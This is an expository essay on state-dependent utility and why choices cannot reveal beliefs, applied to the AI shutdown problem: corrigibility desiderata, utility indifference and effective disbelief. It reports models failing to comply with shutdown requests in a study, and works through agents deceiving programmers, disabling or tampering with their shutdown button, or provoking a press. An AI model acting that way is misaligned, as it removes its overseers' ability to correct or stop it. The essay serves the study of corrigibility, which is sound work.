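# State-Dependent Utility and What Behavior Can Show About an Agent That Is Indifferent to Shutdown

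## Choices, beliefs and the agent with a shutdown button

Economists call utility state-dependent when the value a person places on something depends on their circumstances. A thousand pounds, for example, may be worth more to a person who has fallen ill than to the same person in good health. This assumption is routine in the study of insurance, but it makes an agent's beliefs hard to infer from its choices. A choice can reflect how likely the agent thinks an event is, how much it cares about what happens in that event, or both. A similar problem arises in AI safety. One proposal for keeping an AI system under human control is to make it indifferent to whether people switch it off, but the behavior of such a system is hard to distinguish from that of a system that simply expects nobody to try.

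A system that has never resisted shutdown may not mind being shut down, or it may mind a great deal but have never thought a shutdown likely enough to be worth preventing. An observer cannot tell which from its record so far, but the two explanations can predict different behavior once the system learns that a shutdown is coming.

Researchers already have records of this kind. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and noted how seven AI models responded. Four of the models never failed to comply in sessions drawn from real software developers' conversations, but none complied in every setting. On a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 never failed to comply when it could check the signature on a request, but failed 23% of the time when it could not. A separate model labeled the reasons the agents gave for carrying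 on, but the team cautioned that these labels do not establish an agent's underlying motivation.

### Reading beliefs off choices

The vocabulary for the problem comes from decision theory. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) introduced much of it with the example of a cook making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl. A sixth may be rotten, and the cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. A *state* is one complete way the uncertain part of the world may turn out. Here there are two states, one where the sixth egg is good and one where it is rotten. An *outcome* is what happens to the cook. An *act* yields some outcome in each state, so a table of the problem has one row for each act.

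| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet (10) | no omelet, five good eggs wasted (0) |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted (7) | five-egg omelet (8) |

The numbers in brackets are *utilities*, which measure how much one imaginary cook values each outcome. The cook also assigns each state a *probability*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the cook believes in it. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum, over all states, of the state's probability times the utility of the act's outcome in that state. If the cook gives the egg a 0.8 chance of being good, the expected utility of using the bowl is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, that of using the saucer is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6, and that of throwing the egg away is 7.2, so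 the cook chooses the saucer. At a probability of 0.9, the cook would choose the bowl, because its expected utility would be 9 and the saucer's 8.8.

An observer can also run the calculation backwards. If they know these utilities and see the cook choose the saucer, they can infer that the cook's probability for a good egg lies between 1/3 and 7/8, because outside that range one of the other acts has a higher expected utility. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently built a theory of probability on this kind of inference in the 1920s. Ramsey took the strength of a belief to be roughly how far a person is prepared to act on it. He rejected measuring it by how strongly it is felt, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted.

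A bet is a convenient action to measure, and Gillies describes a betting scheme in *The subjective theory*. A psychologist asks Mr B to name a number q for some event, say rain tomorrow. After Mr B answers, the psychologist chooses a stake S, which may be positive or negative. Mr B pays qS and receives S if it rains. If his real probability is p, he expects to gain (p − q)S, and since he does not know which sign S will have, any q other than p exposes him to a bet he expects to lose. For example, if he thinks rain is 60% likely but names 0.5, the psychologist may set the stake at −£10. He then collects £5 and owes £10 if it rains, an expected loss of £1 by his own estimate. De Finetti used money for the stakes and had his students name such numbers for Italian football matches. Ramsey used utility instead, because he worried that people ignore small sums and that large sums distort their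 choices.

Savage went further and proved that if a person's preferences among acts meet certain conditions, they determine a unique probability for every event and a utility scale that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. He thought it important to learn what a person prefers from decisions rather than from answers to introspective questions. His example again uses eggs. Someone is about to open a brown egg and a white one. An experimenter asks the person to pick one, offers a dollar if it turns out to be good, and promises to swap both eggs for ones of guaranteed quality whatever happens. If the person picks the brown egg, then for that person the brown egg is more likely to be good. Without the swap, the person would have a stake in the condition of the eggs beyond the dollar, and that could affect the guess.

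Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, calls every method that infers beliefs from preferences a version of the *betting approach*. The approach is attractive because, unlike simply asking, it should recover the beliefs on which the agent is ready to act. But it can mislead, as in his example of an expert on a remote country's politics. She believes that a certain candidate will win, and she regards that victory as such a disaster that no sum of money would matter to her if it happened. Her bets are therefore not reliable evidence of what she expects. Savage could avoid this problem by exchanging the eggs in his example, but an election result cannot be exchanged for a harmless one. De Finetti's own definition has the same weakness. Nau (2001), in *De Finetti was Right*, observes that the rates at which people bet money can depend on what money is worth to them in each state as well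 as on what they believe. The general result is a theorem that choices determine only the product of probability and value when values vary with the state.

Economists would describe the expert's case as a failure of *identification*. A kind of data identifies a quantity if different values of the quantity always predict different data. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) tests for this by asking whether we would know the quantity if we had unlimited data of that kind. A second cook, who hates waste, might assign the ruined omelet a utility of −10 instead of 0. This cook uses the saucer when believing an egg is good with probability 0.9, as the first cook does with probability 0.8. An observer who does not know the utilities could watch both cooks use the saucer every morning for a year without learning which one trusts the eggs more. To find out, the observer would need a different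 kind of observation, or an assumption about the utilities that the observer has some reason to accept.

### The shutdown problem

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of defection. The threat restrains the system less than it seems to, because a capable system can plan to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person first. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), including Armstrong, reduced the problem to a small formal model in *Corrigibility*. They called an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its overseers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. The button in their model is a deliberate simplification, and they did not expect anyone to solve the problem by adding one to a machine.

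In the model, the agent takes a first action, and the programmers then press the shutdown button or leave it alone. The agent observes which they did and takes a second action, which may be to shut down. The agent's first action can change the probability of a press, for example by hiding the button, misleading the programmers, or provoking them. This differs from the omelet example, where the cook's choice of the saucer has no effect on whether the egg is fresh.

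Two value scales go into the agent. The *normal utility* states what it should pursue if no press comes. The programmers know that they may have written it badly, which is why they want a button. The *shutdown utility* states what it should pursue after a press. Soares and colleagues take the shutdown utility as given and admit that this is unrealistic, since it is far from obvious what an agent halfway through constructing a building should do on receiving the signal. Stopping the heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby. The task is to combine the two scales into one utility function that meets five desiderata:

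1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. It builds subagents and successors only insofar as they too obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes the normal utility.

The obvious combination uses the normal utility if no press comes and the shutdown utility if one does. It runs into trouble over how much shutting down is worth. Call that amount c. Say the agent's default action yields a normal utility of 100 without a press and leaves the chance of a press at 0.5. Deceiving the programmers would cost 5 units of normal utility and cut the chance to 0.1. The expected utilities are:

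- default: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × c = 50 + 0.5c
- deceive: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × c = 85.5 + 0.1c

The agent prefers deception whenever c is below 88.75. Another action also loses 5 units but raises the chance of a press to 0.9. Its expected utility is 9.5 + 0.9c, which exceeds the default's whenever c is above 101.25. Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent will accept a loss to prevent a press if shutdown is worth too little, and to bring one about if shutdown is worth too much. They consider the second failure potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm to make the programmers press it.

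Setting c at 100, the amount available without a press, removes both incentives in this example. Nearby values also work, but only because deceiving or provoking the programmers loses the agent 5 units of utility. If it lost the agent only 0.1, the safe range would shrink from 12.5 units wide to 0.25. A constant c would also soon stop working, because the agent's prospects change. An agent that wins the lottery then expects more from continuing than from shutting down, and one that suffers a setback expects less.

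Utility indifference adds a compensating term to the agent's utility in the shutdown branch. The term is meant to give both branches the same expected utility whatever the agent does or learns, so that the agent never expects to gain by changing the chance that the button is pressed. The agent keeps accurate beliefs about the button, but until the button is pressed, it provably acts like an ordinary utility maximizer that believes no press will come.

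The worry about plain maximizers extends to a wider class of agents under a theorem that Elliott Thornley published in 2024, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The theorem covers agents that have transitive preferences, plan by reasoning backwards from later choices, and care about tampering with the button only for its consequences. If such an agent prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects with one, it will reliably prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably cause one. Thorstad does not dispute the mathematics but doubts how much it shows about catastrophic risk. An agent's goals might include respect for human wishes, for instance, so anyone arguing from the usefulness of self-preservation has to specify what else the agent values and how heavily. This is a fair restriction on the conclusion, but it also makes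 it more important to know what a given system values, which the general theorems do not establish.

Researchers still use the 2015 desiderata to judge proposals, and how achievable they are depends on the kind of agent. *Corrigibility* itself found no construction that satisfied all five. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a way to alter any goal so that it satisfies the first three and the last, with an extension that addresses the fourth. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five across a class of problems in which, among other things, the agent can tamper with its own reward.

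### Verifying, eliciting and learning

Behavior can serve as evidence about a shutdown agent in at least three ways, and they make different demands on the evidence.

*Verifying* means checking whether a system's conduct supports a claim about it, such as that it is indifferent to a press. ShutdownMod is roughly this kind of test. Across 63,000 runs, Biyani and colleagues put six kinds of shutdown request to the models at ten points in each session. They observed the second action in the three-step model, which is what the agent does once the request has arrived. That action bears on the first desideratum, whereas indifference concerns the first action, where the agent might give something up to make a request more or less likely. Thorstad's dog will pick up something foul on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. Someone who saw only the dog dropping it would not know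 whether the dog would have sneaked off to avoid the command.

*Eliciting* a preference means designing choices so that the answers reveal a preference nobody knew beforehand. The order of questions causes trouble even with people. A hot man who likes a swim best, then a shower, then a beer, will choose the swim, and his ranking of the other two stays hidden. Asking him afterwards does not help, because he would then be choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. Savage reports W. Allen Wallis's remedy, which is to have the man rank all three, draw two at random, and give him the one he ranked higher. An experimenter could offer the agent with the button the trades from the worked example. If the agent gives up 5 units to cut the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1, it values shutdown at less than 88.75, provided it believes those chances. If it turns down both that trade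 and the opposite one, either its value for shutdown lies between 88.75 and 101.25, or its value lies outside that range and it believes the button will not be pressed whatever it does.

Learning preferences from records of past behavior is harder still, because the observer can't control which choices the agent faced. In 1915 Philip Wright pointed out that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which sloped upwards, was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. The prices and quantities were accurate, but the assumption about what had produced them was wrong. Lewbel holds that identification always needs a model of how the data arose, even in a pure experiment. For an AI system's logs, that model has to include what the system believed about the button at the time. An analyst can rule out many values for shutdown by assuming that those beliefs were accurate and finding occasions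 when the system could easily have changed the chance of a press. Without such occasions, even logs of millions of tasks may not rule out any value.

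## Why choices cannot separate probabilities from state-dependent values

The cook who gave the sixth egg a 0.8 chance of being good ranked the saucer first, the bowl second and the bin last, with expected utilities of 8.6, 8 and 7.2. A second cook thinks the egg is as likely to be rotten as good. For the bowl, saucer and bin, this cook's utilities are 16, 14.4 and 11.2 if the egg is good (1.6 times the first cook's) and 0, 2.8 and 3.2 if it is rotten (0.4 times the first cook's). The saucer's expected utility is then 0.5 × 14.4 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 8.6, and the bowl's and bin's are still 8 and 7.2, so the two cooks will make the same choice. They would also agree about any new act that paired an outcome from the good-egg column with one from the rotten-egg column, so an observer could not tell them apart by offering more such acts.

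The multipliers 1.6 and 0.4 are the first cook's probabilities divided by the second's. The same adjustment works for any agent and any number of states.

### The theorem and its proof

Write p(s) for the probability that the agent gives to state s, U(x) for the utility of outcome x, and f(s) for the outcome that act f yields in state s. The agent ranks acts by the sum, over all states, of p(s)U(f(s)). Now take any other probability q that gives zero to the same states as p does, and define a new utility that may depend on the state:

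V(s, x) = p(s)U(x) / q(s)

Where p(s) and q(s) are both zero, V can take any value. An agent with probability q and utility V ranks acts by the sum of q(s)V(s, f(s)). In every state with positive probability, q(s) cancels and leaves p(s)U(f(s)), which is the first agent's term for that state. In every other state, both agents' terms are zero. The two sums are therefore equal for every act, so the agents rank all acts the same way. The proof also works if the first agent's utility depends on the state, with U(s, x) in place of U(x).

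This leaves beliefs almost entirely undetermined. Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that an analyst could describe every agent who satisfies Savage's axioms as having the same belief, for instance that all states are equally likely, and attribute every difference in their behavior to their utilities.

Choices do fix the products p(s)U(s, x), up to two kinds of change. Multiplying all the products by one positive number multiplies every act's total by that number, and adding a constant to all the products in one state adds that constant to every act's total. Neither changes the ranking of acts. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, proved from weaker axioms than Savage's that no other change preserves the ranking. For example, if the products were doubled in one state only, the agent would give up more in the other states for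 a gain in that one, so some of its choices would change.

Within a single state, then, choices show how the agent orders the outcomes and how differences in utility compare in size. Baccelli observes that most decision theorists want nothing more from a utility scale, so the theorem undermines the measurement of belief much more than that of desire. Choices do not show how a gain in one state compares in value with a gain in another.

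The free constants also mean that bets do not show which state an agent would prefer to be in. Adding a million to the utility of every outcome in which it rains would not change any bet on the weather. But if the agent can influence which state comes about, the constant affects what it gains by doing so. This is why the value of shutting down, c, mattered so much to the agent with the button.

### The wife's bet

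In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2025) adapts a standard example. A man is completely paralyzed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological condition, and nobody knows whether he will recover within the year. An economist wants to know how likely his wife thinks recovery is. She loves him, and extra money would be worth more to her if he were well. To keep the arithmetic simple, Tsakas assumes that within each state, every extra dollar is worth the same to her.

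Suppose she gives recovery a probability of 0.5, and that a dollar is worth three units of utility to her if he recovers and one if he does not. The economist offers her a ticket that pays $100 if he recovers. At a price of $75, she would gain $25 if he recovers and lose $75 if he does not. The gain adds 0.5 × 3 × 25 = 37.5 to her expected utility and the loss subtracts 0.5 × 1 × 75 = 37.5, so $75 is the most she will pay. A second woman, who values money equally in both states and gives recovery a probability of 0.75, would also pay up to $75. For the opposite ticket, which pays $100 if he stays paralyzed, both women would pay up to $25.

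The formula for V produces the second woman from the first. Dividing the wife's products, 1.5 and 0.5, by the probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 makes a dollar worth two units in both states. Other beliefs fit her bets equally well:

| Probability of recovery | Value of a dollar if he recovers | Value of a dollar if he stays paralyzed | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 0.56 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
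| 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.67 | 5 | 1.5 and 0.5 |

The error can be much larger. In an earlier paper, *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, Tsakas (2022) imagines that the wife will pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays out $100,000 if her husband stays paralyzed. An economist who assumed that money was worth the same to her in both states would conclude that she gives recovery a 90% chance. She actually gives it a 10% chance, and a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

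Asking the wife for a probability and paying her for accuracy does not reveal what she believes. Under the most popular method, the quadratic scoring rule, she receives a flat fee minus a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between her report and what happens. If money is worth the same to her in both states, she does best by reporting her true belief. But the wife who believes 0.5 cares less about money in one state, so she does best by reporting 0.75, which puts the larger penalty in that state.

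A different payment rule would have the same problem. Under nearly all the methods in use, each report earns a payment that depends on the state, so choosing a report means choosing an act. The wife who believes 0.5 and the woman who believes 0.75 rank all such acts the same way, so the same report is best for both. At least one of them therefore has no reason to prefer telling the truth.

### What Savage's axioms rule out

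Savage nevertheless proved that preferences meeting his conditions determine a unique probability. Two of those conditions, his third and fourth postulates, are supposed to keep the value of outcomes from varying with the state. Both concern preferences among acts, because those are the only data his theory uses.

The third postulate, P3, requires that a person who prefers one outcome to another still prefer it given any event that makes a difference to their choices. Someone who prefers carrying an umbrella when it rains but prefers not carrying one when it is sunny violates P3. The fourth postulate, P4, requires that the size of the prize not affect which of two events a person would rather bet on. If you would rather bet on a white Christmas than on a wet Easter when the prize is $100, you should prefer the same bet when the prize is $10.

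The wife satisfies both. She prefers more money to less whether or not her husband recovers, and at any stake she would rather bet on his recovery than against it. Savage's theorem therefore applies to her, and it yields a unique probability of 0.75 for his recovery.

Leonard Savage knew of the difficulty. Robert Aumann wrote to him on 8 January 1971 about the case of a man whose wife is gravely ill, in a letter that Jacques Drèze published in 1987 as an appendix to one of his own papers. In his reply, Savage defended the freedom to attach any outcome to any state. He said he could imagine the wife dying in the medical sense while her husband still had her back in good health. An act could then have the same outcome in both states, but no experimenter can offer such an act. Tsakas quotes Savage as conceding that the problem was "serious" and saying he was "willing to live with it until something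 better comes along".

Baccelli's 2017 paper on betting and belief uses Aumann's case to distinguish four kinds of state-dependence. Mrs. Smith faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and she wants his honest opinion of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets. If she lives, a sum of money x is worth x to him. Each kind of state-dependence is a different way her death might change that value.

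| If she dies, Mr. Smith would be | Value of a sum x if she dies | His belief that she will live | Postulate he violates | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cautious | √x | 1/2 | P4 | no consistent ranking of events by likelihood |
| ascetic | −x | 2/3 | P3 | her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| devastated | the same for every x | 1/2 | neither | she is certain to live |
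| downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | neither | she will live, with probability 2/3 |

The cautious husband would take fewer risks without his wife's support. He can bet either on her death, which he thinks has probability 0.5, or on an event with probability 0.1 in which she lives. With a prize of 100, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to him and the other bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. With a prize of 9, the bet on her death is worth 1.5 and the other only 0.9. The event he prefers to bet on changes with the prize, so P4 fails. Baccelli emphasizes that this does not make him irrational, because P4 requires him to have the same attitude to risk whether his wife lives or dies. Karni and Schmeidler make a similar point about life insurance: a customer may reasonably be more averse to risk on behalf of surviving relatives than when still alive to cope with a loss.

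If his wife died, the ascetic husband would give up worldly things and regard money as a burden. Overall he still prefers more money to less, because he thinks she will probably live. But a bet of 1 on her death is worth −1/3 to him, while a bet of 1 on an impossible event is worth 0. Inferring his beliefs from his bets would therefore imply that he considers the impossible event more likely than her death. No probability fits this ranking, so his choices at least reveal that Savage's method has failed.

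In the other two cases, the method returns a number with no sign of a problem. If his wife died, the downhearted husband would carry on but enjoy everything half as much, so the products for life and death are 0.5 and 0.25, and the method gives his wife a 2/3 chance of living. The wife in Tsakas's example is downhearted in this sense, and the election expert is devastated.

Tsakas traces much of the confusion to two assumptions with similar names. *State-independent preferences*, which P3 and P4 ensure, guarantee that at least one pair of a probability and a state-independent utility fits the agent's choices. *State-independent utility* is the further assumption that this pair is the agent's true probability and utility.

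Even the state-independent pair depends on how the observer describes the outcomes. In *State-Dependent Utilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) argued that Savage's probability is unique only after the observer decides which outcomes count as constant, meaning the same in every state. In their example, the prizes are sums in two currencies and the states are different exchange rates between them.

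Suppose a dollar buys 100 yen in one state, 125 in another and 150 in a third. An agent is indifferent among three tickets, each of which pays one dollar in a different state and nothing in the other two. If a dollar is worth the same in all three states, the agent must give each state a probability of 1/3. But the same tickets pay 100, 125 and 150 yen. If instead a yen is worth the same in all three states, and twice as many yen are worth twice as much, the agent must give less probability to the states in which the ticket pays more yen. The probabilities are then about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27.

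Both descriptions fit every choice the agent makes, and each has a state-independent utility. But a dollar and a yen cannot both have constant value if the exchange rate between them changes from state to state, so at least one description is wrong. An economist who knows that the agent lives in Ohio might reasonably treat the dollar's value as constant, but would be relying on where the agent lives rather than on its choices among the three tickets.

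### Null events

Devastation affects the evidence more drastically than the other cases do. Savage calls an event *null* for an agent if changing what happens in it never changes the agent's choices. More exactly, an event is null if, for any act and any outcomes x and y, the agent is indifferent between the act with its outcomes in the event replaced by x and the same act with them replaced by y.

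An event can be null for two reasons. Suppose it consists of a single state s, which contributes p(s)U(s, x) to the expected utility of an act that yields x there. If p(s) is zero, this is zero for every x. If p(s) is positive but U(s, x) is the same number k for every x, s contributes p(s)k to every act, which cancels when the agent compares any two acts. In both cases the agent's choices depend only on what happens in the other states. Baccelli calls an event *cognitively null* if the agent gives it no probability and *conatively null* if nothing that happens in it matters to the agent.

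Savage's method treats every null event as cognitively null, meaning that the agent gives it zero probability, so it represents the devastated husband as sure his wife will live, though he believes she has an even chance. He would make the same bets if he gave her a 1% chance, because an expected utility of 0.01 × x plus a constant ranks sums of money in the same order as x. Mrs. Smith therefore could not discover the difference from any series of bets, however long.

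The theorem above is slightly weaker than it could be because it required q to give zero to the same states as p. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane also described the admissible probabilities as limited only by the null states. Baccelli's later paper shows that this limit is too strict. If p gives zero to a state, an alternative q can give it any probability below 1, as long as the new utility is constant there. The only firm requirement is that q give positive probability to every state that is not null, since a probability of zero would make what happens there irrelevant. An observer with a full record of choices that satisfies all of Savage's axioms can conclude that the agent considers some events possible, but not that it considers any event impossible or thinks one of two possible events more likely than the other.

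For an AI system, its own shutdown could be a null event for either reason.

### Whether the convention is harmless

Savage's procedure gives a single set of probabilities because it assumes that each outcome has the same utility in every state. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, Karni (2008) calls this assumption a convention because no choice among acts could refute it. He argues that even if people have beliefs that probabilities can measure, nobody can test whether the probabilities from Savage's model represent those beliefs.

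An older view among theorists is that this does no harm. All the admissible pairs of probability and utility predict the same choices, so a theorist who wants to predict choices may as well use the simplest pair. On this view, 0.75 summarizes how the wife bets, and whether it matches something in her head is not an economic question.

The agreement often survives new evidence, which strengthens this defense. Suppose the wife sees a scan result that is three times as likely if her husband will recover as if he will not. If her probability that he will recover was 0.5, it is now 0.75, and with money worth three times as much to her if he recovers, she will pay up to $90 for the ticket. On the conventional account, her probability was 0.75 and is now 0.9, and she will also pay up to $90. Karni and Schmeidler note that two analysts who start from different admissible probabilities and update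 them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, reach different probabilities but still predict the same choices.

Karni and Schmeidler also show that a convention can be useful when state-independence fails. For example, Kenneth Arrow showed that an investor who dislikes risk will buy at least a little of a risky asset exactly when its expected return is higher than that of a safe one. If utility depends on the state, "expected return" has no definite meaning, because the probabilities are not unique. Karni and Schmeidler restore the result by choosing the probabilities that make a small gain worth the same in every state, given what the investor already owns.

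They do not claim that the resulting number is the investor's belief, and the example of the cautious husband shows why. If he owns 4 units of money, a little more money is worth a quarter as much to him if his wife dies as if she lives, and the convention puts her chance of living at 0.8. If he owns 25 units, it is worth a tenth as much, and the convention puts her chance at 0.91. The number changes with his wealth, but he believes her chance is 0.5 in both cases, because being richer gives him no information about the operation.

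Whether this matters depends on how the probability will be used. If an insurer wants only to predict which policies the wife will buy, Tsakas agrees that any admissible pair will do. Others need to know what she believes. In one of Tsakas's earlier examples, the husband's employer will extend his contract only if his chance of recovering is above 80%, and relies on the wife's opinion. Applying the convention to her insurance choices gives 90%, but she believes the chance is 10%, so the employer extends the contract based on an opinion she does not hold. Mrs. Smith would be in a worse position than the employer if she agreed to the operation because of her husband's bets.

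Simplicity does little to justify assuming state-independent utility in these cases. Baccelli accepts that theorists may keep a simple assumption that is only roughly true if their theory depends on it. But no observation of choices could show that this assumption is even roughly true of the wife, since the rival accounts predict the same choices. Economics as a whole does not depend on it either, as insurance researchers routinely assume that utility is state-dependent. Theorists need the assumption mainly to infer beliefs from bets, and it can make those inferences wrong.

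Past choices can also fail to predict later ones when the agent learns something other than a piece of evidence to weigh. Suppose a doctor whom the wife trusts completely tells her that her husband's chance of recovery is exactly 0.5. If she already believed that, she has learned nothing and will still pay $75 for the ticket. If she believed 0.75 and valued money equally in both states, she will now pay only $50. Economists have devised several ways to exploit such differences, using richer choices or rankings of hypothetical situations.

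The agreement can also break down when people influence the events they bet on. Karni describes an insurer whose customer can reduce the chance of a claim by taking care. The insurer's model may fit all the customer's original choices but contain the wrong probabilities and utilities. When new information forces a change of policy, the insurer may offer terms that the customer will gladly accept but that no longer give the customer enough reason to take care.

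## Why an indifferent agent acts as if the button will never be pressed

The wife in Tsakas's example could bet on her husband's recovery but could not influence it, whereas an agent with a shutdown button can influence whether anyone presses it. Soares and colleagues adapted one of Armstrong's ideas into a compensating term meant to ensure that the agent gains nothing by using that influence. Because of the formula for that term, the agent also acts, until the button is pressed, as if it were sure no one would press it.

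### The compensating term

Let N be the normal utility, S the shutdown utility, and a₁ the action the agent takes before it learns whether the programmers have pressed the button. Soares and colleagues define its overall utility as:

- N, if the programmers do not press the button
- S + f(a₁), if they do

The compensating term f(a₁) depends on this first action but not on the second, which the agent takes afterwards. It has to make the agent expect the same utility with a press as without one, whatever its first action was. Write E[N | no press; a₁] for the normal utility the agent expects if it takes a₁ and no press follows, and E[S | press; a₁] for the shutdown utility it expects if a press does follow. The requirement is then

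E[S | press; a₁] + f(a₁) = E[N | no press; a₁]

which rearranges to

f(a₁) = E[N | no press; a₁] − E[S | press; a₁]

The first term of f adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press. The second term subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause a press either.

This definition uses the expected shutdown utility, which depends on what the agent does after a press. The designers can work that out before they know f, so the definition is not circular. Although the agent's overall utility includes f, f(a₁) adds the same amount to every second action and so cannot affect which of them is best. After a press, the agent picks the second action with the highest S. The same observation proves Theorem 3 in *Corrigibility*: an agent that sees a press chooses its second action as an agent with only the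 shutdown utility would.

The expected utility of a first action now takes three steps to calculate. Let p be the probability of a press after a₁.

1. If no press comes, the agent expects E[N | no press; a₁], because its utility in that case is just N.
2. If a press comes, it expects E[S | press; a₁] + f(a₁). Substituting the formula for f cancels the shutdown utility and leaves E[N | no press; a₁].
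3. Its overall expectation is (1 − p) × E[N | no press; a₁] + p × E[N | no press; a₁], which equals E[N | no press; a₁].

The comparison no longer depends on the probability of a press or on the shutdown utility. It follows that, of any two first actions, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected normal utility given no press (Theorem 4). It will not give up any normal utility just to make a press more or less likely.

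Theorem 5 compares the indifferent agent with one that has only the normal utility and believes the button will not be pressed. The two choose the same first action, since both rank first actions by E[N | no press; a₁]. If the button is not pressed, they also choose the same second action, because the indifferent agent's utility is then N. *Human Control* (2023), a later analysis of shutdown algorithms, describes the indifferent agent as "effectively assuming that a shutdown instruction cannot occur" when it takes its first action, though its actual beliefs may be accurate.

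### Leaving the button alone

Suppose an agent can start work right away or disable the button first. If it leaves the button alone, its work is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 0.3. Disabling the button takes time, which lowers the value of the work to 9, but it reduces the chance of a press to 0. Shutting down is worth 0. The table gives the expected utility of each action for three agents. The plain agent has accurate beliefs and receives no compensation for a press.

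| First action | Plain agent | Indifferent agent | False-belief agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Disable the button | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The plain agent expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 from leaving the button alone, so it disables it. If the indifferent agent leaves the button alone, f is 10 − 0 = 10, so it expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (0 + 10) = 10. The false-belief agent also expects 10, because it is certain it will finish its work. Neither of these two agents has a reason to spend 1 unit disabling the button.

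The indifferent agent would still expect 10 whether the chance of a press were 0.01 or 0.99. Armstrong proved a similar result in 2010 for a random event such as a quantum measurement, showing that the agent's decisions before the event are the same whatever the event's probability. So even an observer who knows exactly how such an agent works can't tell from its first action how likely it thinks a press is. An observer can learn more from the plain agent, which disables the button if it thinks the chance of a press is above 0.1 and leaves it alone if it thinks the chance is lower.

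To calculate f for an action, the agent needs the shutdown utility it expects if the button is pressed. If the action disables the button completely, a press is impossible and the calculation divides zero by zero. This is harmless in theory, because the result would be multiplied by a probability of zero, but Armstrong warned that it could cause errors in a real implementation. That was one reason he suggested tying the agent's indifference to a quantum measurement. If disabling the button left a one-in-a-million chance of a press, the formula would work normally and the total would still be 9.

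Both agents leave the button alone only because disabling it gets in the way of their work. If the button's wiring blocked a useful socket, so that removing it raised the value of the work to 10.1, both would remove it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) finds the same pattern in a different construction, where an agent runs a car factory. The agent leaves the button alone if tampering with it means building fewer cars, but has a reason to tamper if that increases production. The paper proposes making tampering require a lot of resources. In one design, a process inside the agent's computing core checks for regular permission messages that a remote center signs with a key unknown to the agent. The operators press the button by telling the center to stop sending these messages.

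How designers set the compensation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version that compensates the system for shutting down by giving it whatever it would expect to receive from the point at which it reaches the button. The system accepts shutdown if going around the button is slightly worse, but it still has an incentive to go around if doing so is better.

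### When a constant reward is enough

A much simpler compensatory reward works if the agent cannot influence the event. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event *unriggable* if, after any history of actions and observations, its probability does not depend on the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions). A fair coin toss is unriggable for most agents, but most agents can influence whether a shutdown button is pressed.

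An agent that is certain a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. A second agent knows that the coin is fair, but its total reward if the coin lands heads is fixed, whatever else has happened. It will also bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet makes no difference to it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's Theorem 13 generalizes this example. Let Z be an unriggable event with probability z, where z is less than 1, and let R be the agent's original reward. Replace R with a constant c whenever Z happens. The expected reward of a policy is then

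z × c + (1 − z) × E[R | not Z; policy]

Since the policy can't change z, the first term and the factor 1 − z in the second are the same for every policy, whatever the value of c. The agent therefore ranks policies by E[R | not Z; policy], exactly as an agent with the original reward would if it thought Z impossible. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this *effective disbelief*.

One example is a robot working at a concert. At the door, it decides which customers get an "18 and over" wristband, and later it earns 1 for each drink it sells to someone wearing one. It loses 1 for asking a customer for ID. Half the customers are adults, and each customer's appearance has a two-thirds chance of correctly showing whether they are an adult or a minor. Humans check 1% of customers, correct any wristband mistakes, and fine the robot 1 for each. The robot does best by giving everyone a wristband, which earns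 an average of 0.99 per customer. Giving wristbands only to people who look like adults would earn about 0.5.

Now suppose the robot gets a reward of 0 whenever no human checks the customer. It still knows that checks are rare, but it acts as if a human will check every customer. When a human does check, giving out a wristband earns the robot an average reward of 1/3 if the customer looks like an adult and -1/3 if they look too young. Refusing earns 0 in either case, so the robot gives wristbands only to people who look like adults.

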